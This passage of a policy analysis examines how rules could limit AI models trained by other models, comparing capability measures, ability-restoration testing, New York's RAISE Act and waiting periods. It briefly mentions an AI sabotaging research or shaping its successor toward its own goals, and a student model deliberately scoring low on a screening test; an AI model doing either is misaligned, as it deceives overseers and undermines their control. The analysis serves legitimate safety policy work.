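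Anthropic has an absolute threshold for the same danger. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

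That view draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the estimate that progress had roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The interval extends well above and below the threshold. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

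The threshold is close to what a self-improvement ban is meant to prevent, but it applies to a whole company. Staff use several models at once, and the effect on progress appears only after months of use. A regulator deciding whether one student may finish training needs faster tests, such as research tasks and short trials comparing the student with the teacher. The company-wide figure is more useful for deciding how strict those tests should be.

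### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some models are uneven by design. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters that it intended to let anyone download. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

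| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over K3. Most of its hacking ability probably came from its general coding skill, because coding and hacking overlap a great deal and K3.1 Pro is very good at coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

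Whether K3.1 Pro counts as ahead depends on the comparison. It has far surpassed K3, which was in effect its first teacher, but it is behind DeepSeek's model and the version without the cuts. Whether it counts as safe depends on the threshold. The cuts kept it below a threshold of 85%, but it would exceed a threshold of 60% with or without them.

Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training. A rule based on pretraining loss would therefore have missed the whole change.

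### Restoring a missing ability

A student's weakness in a dangerous subject is reassuring only if it lasts. When a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the ability is usually still there, and a little further training can bring it out. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should work better, because the model never learns it.

The evidence partly supports this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data of fairly small models. The models stayed weak in the subject through long retraining on such text, and resisted that retraining far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, which in the four-step example amounts to making up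 for the weak step.

The retraining method probably matters a great deal too. In the 2026 experiments by Tang and Yang and by Cai and colleagues, fairly small changes in method largely decided whether models learned new facts or skills. Neither experiment involved dangerous subjects, but they suggest that a tester who fails to restore an ability may only have chosen the wrong method.

Removal therefore looks most promising for rare knowledge that a model can't work out on its own, and least promising for skills that develop from general ability, such as hacking, which develops from programming.

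Testers can deal with this by trying to restore the ability themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did so before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a model to be as strong as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. This relative comparison supported an absolute verdict, and it used the restored model's scores instead of the original's.

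The same procedure would work for a student and its teacher. The regulator would set a retraining budget that matches what a serious attacker could spend, and count an ability as missing only if an outside team failed to restore it within that budget. For a student that anyone can download, the budget should allow for falling costs, because nobody can recall the model later. MIRI's draft assumes that the cost of training in general falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 million to restore today would cost about $37,000 to restore in three years.

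## Which training practices each measure would allow

The measures give different results for the invented student. The table shows each measure's result under a rule that forbids a student from surpassing its immediate teacher.

| Measure | Result | Has the student surpassed its teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Any task | 12 points ahead in mathematics, too much for luck | Yes |
| Every task (dominance) | Clearly behind on factual knowledge and long tasks | No |
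| Plain average | 52.7 to the teacher's 55 | No |
| Average with mathematics and coding counted double | 57.75 to 57.5 | Yes, barely |
| Capability index | About 1 point behind | No |
| Pretraining loss | Distillation after pretraining leaves the base model's loss unchanged | Same answer as before the training |
| Effective compute, all six tests | About 0.6 times the teacher's | No |
| Effective compute, mathematics only | About 16 times the teacher's | Yes |
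| Biology | 4 points ahead, which could be luck | Unproven |
| Cyber tasks | 4 points behind, which could be luck | Unproven |

The developer could truthfully tell a regulator that this student is weaker than its teacher, and a critic could truthfully say the opposite. The outcome depends on how the rule is worded, so legislators should choose the wording based on which kinds of training it would stop.

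### Six practices under the same rules

No regulator has judged these practices under a rule of this kind, so the verdicts below are inferences from how the measures work and from the experiments described earlier. They apply to tests that compare the student with its immediate teacher. "Overall score" covers averages, indexes and effective compute. The last column is for a rule that compares only dangerous abilities.

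| Practice | Any task | Every task | Overall score | Pretraining loss | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing a frontier model | Often forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits | Usually permits |
| Teaching reasoning to a strong base model | Forbids | Usually permits | Forbids if the student ends up ahead | Forbids if the student's base predicts better | Depends on the subject |
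| Merging specialist teachers | Forbids | Permits | Depends on which teacher counts | Permits if all share a base | Depends on the subject |
| Weak teacher, stronger student | Forbids | Usually forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Usually forbids |
| Repeated rounds on filtered outputs | Forbids | Usually permits | Forbids, unless each step fits a margin | Permits | Depends on the subject |
| AI feedback | Usually forbids | Usually permits | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge's base | Depends on the subject |

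The compromise is meant to protect compression. A small student nearly always ends up behind its teacher overall, so only the "any task" rule is likely to stop compression, and for poor reasons. Kajitsuka and colleagues' half-billion-parameter student beat a teacher 28 times its size at tracking swapped objects, but nobody would call it the stronger model. Permitting compression makes sense if the aim is to prevent self-improvement, but it does nothing to limit spread.

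Teaching reasoning to a strong base model is more worrying. The student may already know more than its teacher and lack only the habit of working through problems step by step. A laboratory could use last year's reasoning model to teach this habit to this year's base model, and produce a model better than either. A rule against self-improvement should cover this practice. A rule based on an overall score would do so once the student scored higher than its teacher, but a rule that required the student to be better at every task would not if the student remained worse at even one.

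When a student is merged from several specialist teachers, whether it has surpassed its teacher depends on whether it is compared with each specialist or with the whole panel. The better of Chang and colleagues' two students beat every individual teacher on average score, but not the whole panel. The panel seems the fairer comparison for a single merger, since the developer already has all the specialists. Over several cycles, comparing with the panel is too lenient, because the developer can train new and better specialists from the merged student.

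Training a stronger student with a weak teacher breaks almost every rule from the start, because the student is already ahead. When Burns and colleagues began training GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 was far more capable than the teacher. They were studying how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, so a ban would obstruct safety research and prevent very little. A better test would be whether the student ends up ahead of both its teacher and its own earlier version. If the teacher scores 40, training has produced a more capable model when the student goes from 80 to 88, but not when it goes from 80 to 78.

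A ban on self-improvement is mainly aimed at repeated rounds of training in which each model trains its successor on its own filtered outputs. The successors mostly improve at work that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so the "every task" measure could permit the whole series. An overall score with no margin would forbid the first round that raised the score. With a margin, it would permit round after round as long as each gain stayed within the margin, unless the rule also measured gains from a frozen baseline. The gains might run out anyway if Yue and colleagues are right that such training teaches no new kinds of reasoning.

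Comparing a student with its teacher can be meaningless when the student is trained on AI feedback. If the teacher is a small model that only scores answers and can't write them, every student surpasses it at writing. Testers could instead check whether the student judges answers better than its teacher does, which would also indicate whether it could train the next model. The effect of feedback also depends on what the teacher rewards. Feedback on proofs can make a student better at mathematics than its teacher, while feedback on when to refuse a request mostly changes the student's behaviour. A rule that stopped developers from training models to refuse dangerous requests would make those models less safe.

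### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

An "any task" rule forbids too much and an "every task" rule forbids too little. Both problems get worse as testers add subjects.

Consider a test of 20 subjects, and assume for simplicity that the results are independent. A student with a 10% chance of being truly ahead on each subject has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of being ahead on at least one. The "any task" rule would therefore forbid most students that are weaker than their teachers nearly everywhere. A student with a 95% chance of being ahead on each subject has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of being ahead on all of them, so the "every task" rule would permit nearly two-thirds of the students that are stronger nearly everywhere.

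The "any task" measure would restrict specialised students most, because developers usually train them to be very good at one thing. It would have banned Phi-4, which beat GPT-4o on only two of 13 tests. It would probably also have banned Feng and colleagues' medical student, which was worse than its fine-tuned teacher on average but better at finding medical terms.

A developer gives up very little to evade the "every task" measure, because it can choose a weakness that few customers care about. Users may also be able to make up for that weakness. For example, a search tool would probably close much of the hypothetical student's gap in factual knowledge.

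The regulator is also more likely to find out that it has wrongly blocked a student than that it has wrongly permitted one, because developers will complain only when they are blocked. A complaint allows someone to correct the mistake, whereas a wrongly permitted student can go on to teach the next one. This is a reason to be strict about the abilities the rule exists to control, but not about translation.

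### The result comes after the training

A developer can't measure the student's scores before training it, so a rule can require a forecast, tests at checkpoints, or a stop when the student reaches the limit. The best mix depends mainly on how long the training takes.

Developers can forecast the results of a long pretraining run by extrapolating from smaller models. Distillation is harder to forecast, as the wide differences between Chaganti's three runs of one recipe suggest. Developers should still file a forecast, because a student that far exceeds it warrants closer inspection.

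At checkpoints, the developer has to stop before the student reaches the margin, because the tests take time and contain errors. For 90% confidence that the student is still within the margin when the test ends, the developer should stop when its estimated lead reaches

margin − gain during the test − 1.28 × standard error.

If the margin is 2 index points, the student gains 1 point during testing, and the standard error is 1.5 points, the developer must stop training when the student's measured score is still about 0.9 points below its teacher's. Pausing training during each test would raise this threshold to about 0.1 points above the teacher's score, but would leave the chips idle.

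Checkpoints work for runs that last weeks or months, but many distillation jobs are far too short. Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. On the 16 chips in Scher and colleagues' calculation, that would take about three hours, much less time than a proper evaluation. For such a job, the rule could let the developer finish training but require the student to stay sealed until it passes. Until then, nobody could release it, use it for other work or use it to train another model. If it failed, the developer would have to delete it. Someone could still steal the sealed model, which is a small risk if the model is well below any danger threshold and a serious one otherwise.

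Someone also needs the power to order a stop. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The legal argument against banning an outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, argues that this definition would fail in court. Nobody can show that a company has broken a rule based on the final harm until that harm has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce the rule.

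The lawyer gives examples of laws that apply earlier. European data protection law allows fines for poor security even if nobody breaks in. European product liability law makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took care. Nuclear agreements use exact thresholds, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The lawyer wants similar thresholds for AI and suggests, only as illustrations, abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving people systematically.

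TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* questions whether the difficulty of defining AGI is a real obstacle to a ban, since the legal system often uses fuzzy definitions. A lawyer replies that ordinary law can tolerate mistakes, and that the threat of prison deters people from doing things that might be illegal. A ban on AGI would more likely rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does. Companies would then treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, following the letter of the rule while still doing most of what it was meant to prevent.

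A rule against surpassing the teacher is less vulnerable to this argument, because testers can measure the student before it harms anyone. But the rule still limits a result, so a developer can't be sure in advance that a training run is legal. That doesn't seem to make the rule unworkable. The ban on nuclear tests with any explosive yield, which the lawyer also cites, limits a result too, and it works because the limit is a number that other countries can check. The lawyer's criticism would apply in full if the rule left "surpassed" undefined, but the word could be nearly as exact as the yield limit if the rule named the tests, the baseline and the margin.

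The lawyer also wants strict liability, under which a company is responsible even if it didn't intend to break the rule. This would help because it is very hard to prove that a developer meant the student to surpass its teacher. To avoid punishing a developer whose cheap copy turned out unexpectedly well, the rule could treat sealing the student and reporting it promptly as compliance.

An exact definition must also cover abilities that a little retraining would restore in the student. Similarly, the US assault weapons ban of 1994 applied to new magazines that held more than 10 rounds or could readily be converted to do so.

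### New York's distillation clause

Legislators can regulate a student based on which model it learned from, which avoids measuring it against its teacher. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally did this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026.

| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of training compute | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
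| Student distilled from a frontier model | Also a frontier model if its own training compute cost more than $5 million | Not mentioned |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |

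The descent clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) still required comparing the student with its teacher, because the definition of distillation covered supervised learning in which a larger model trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A lawyer could have argued that a student far better than its teacher was not similar to it and was therefore exempt. The invented student would have been as hard to classify under this clause as under a rule against surpassing the teacher.

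The definition also left out several of the six practices. Training on AI feedback normally uses reinforcement learning, which isn't supervised. In repeated rounds, the teacher and student are often the same size. The clause applied only to students of models that themselves met the compute and cost thresholds, so a student's own students would have been exempt too.

The $5 million threshold would have exempted students that were cheap to train. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, including pretraining, so it would have been exempt even with a frontier model as its teacher.

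The amended law has no such clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, confirms that the legislature removed it and took the new definition almost word for word from California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate bill 8828, counts compute from the original training run and any later modifications the developer makes to an existing model, but doesn't mention compute used for a separate teacher. As in the EU's guidelines, the teacher's compute appears to count toward the total for a student that starts from a copy of the teacher's parameters, but not for one that learns from the teacher's answers.

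The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state had opened registration for large developers by mid-November.

Descent has an advantage as a legal test because a developer knows which teacher it is using before training starts. It is better suited to limiting spread than to limiting self-improvement, since it does not distinguish a poor copy from a better successor. It would also be hard to extend, because so much of the web is now model-written that a law covering every model trained on another model's text would apply to almost any new model.

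### Waiting periods

Time limits also avoid the need to compare the student with its teacher. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has started with its own limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei proposes a legal limit of 60 to 90 days.

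A waiting period limits how often a developer can use one student to teach the next. If training each student takes 30 days, the developer can complete 365 / (30 + wait) rounds a year, with the wait measured in days. The last column shows the most a series of students could gain if each may exceed its immediate teacher by 2 index points.

| Wait | Rounds a year | Largest gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
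| None | 12.2 | 24 points |
| 14 days | 8.3 | 17 points |
| 60 days | 4.1 | 8 points |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 6 points |

With a 2-point margin, a 14-day wait would allow gains of more than 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for the best models. A 60-day wait would allow a little over half that rate. Without a margin, a wait doesn't limit how much a developer can gain in one round.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least several months earlier, perhaps nine. At Epoch's rate, a nine-month-old teacher would be about 10 index points behind the newest models. Lifland and colleagues add that the delay would postpone when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals. Auditors would need to check what staff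 use each model for, which is harder than checking its age.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency require companies to limit either how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models. A growth limit would need a measure of capability and a starting point, so it would raise many of the same problems as comparing a student with its teacher.

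### A combined rule

No single measure handles all six practices well, but several measures together come closer. A combined rule for students trained on another model's text, probabilities or scores might have four parts.

1. Testers compare the finished student with a frozen baseline model, which the regulator replaces on a published schedule.
2. The student's capability index may be at most 2 points above the baseline's, however many generations separate the two.
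3. Biology, cyberattack and AI research each have a fixed limit, whatever the index. An outside team first tries to restore any missing abilities.
4. The developer has to show with 90% probability that the student is within the overall margin, and with 95% confidence that it is below each fixed limit. The student stays sealed until then.

If the invented student's teacher is the baseline, the student's estimated index is 1 point lower. With a standard error of 1.5, the chance that it exceeds the margin is about 2%, so the student passes the overall test. If the limit for biology is 50%, the student narrowly passes with 44% on 200 questions, because the upper end of the one-sided 95% range is 49.8%. It passes easily on cyber tasks, where the upper end is about 31%. None of the six tests measures AI research directly, and the student's strength in mathematics could be useful there. The student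 would have to stay sealed until it had passed a research test and the outside team had tried to restore missing abilities.

Compressed models would usually pass. A series of self-trained successors could gain only 2 points in total before the next baseline, and a model merged from specialists would face the same limit. Developers could use AI feedback, and nobody would have to compare a student with a judge that can't write. In research with weak teachers, the stronger student might be over the limit before the experiment began, so this work would need an exemption for sealed models, and the regulator would have to watch that exemption closely.

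### What the combined rule would cost

Because the developer bears the burden of proof, the rule will block some harmless students. With a standard error of 1.5, a student that exactly matches the baseline would fail about 48% of the time. Halving the standard error would reduce that to about 8%, but would require roughly four times as many test questions.

Most small students would need much less testing. If a student is estimated to be 10 points behind the baseline, a rough test with a standard error of 4 is enough to show that it is within the margin, and takes about a seventh as many questions as the full test. The fixed limits take more work to check, because they may require complete simulations and attempts to restore abilities. A regulator could require those only for students that do well on a short screening test in the dangerous subject. This would keep costs down for small developers,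 but might miss a student that deliberately scored low on the screening test.

### Objections to the combined rule

One objection is that the rule no longer has much to do with the teacher. A developer could train an equally capable model using human text and more compute, and the rule would not apply. Extending the rule to all training would close this gap but turn it into a general limit on AI capability. The objection seems correct. A special rule for AI-trained models makes sense only if training by other models is an especially fast or poorly supervised way to make progress. Otherwise, legislators who want a general limit should argue for one openly.

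The baseline is also open to dispute. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A human baseline would change slowly, but models are already far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so combining the results across tasks would be even harder than when comparing a student with its teacher.

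OpenAI also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The same criticism would apply to the combined rule if the regulator raised the baseline whenever the industry asked. Publishing the schedule in advance would help, and the law could also make each increase depend on evidence about safeguards, but a legislature could still change the law.

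Lifland and colleagues regard capability limits as imperfect proxies for risk. Ideally, they would have independent assessors limit the risk itself, for example to less than 1% existential risk a month. A developer could then use a more capable model if it had strong evidence that the model was safe. But they acknowledge that risk assessments are subjective, which makes this approach less robust if a government is incompetent or acts in bad faith. Fixed scores are easier to check but also easier to game. Ease of checking seems more important for a first law, since a court would have to settle disputes.

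A national rule could also hold back foreign competitors, which weakens another common objection, that it would only help them. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have weaker ones to distil and steal. How much this would slow Chinese developers is uncertain, because they also do their own research.

The rule could also take effect too late. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the best models improve by 14 index points a year, they would gain about 21 points in that time, more than ten times the combined rule's margin. Legislators should therefore put the method for choosing the baseline model into the law and leave the model to be named when the rule takes effect.
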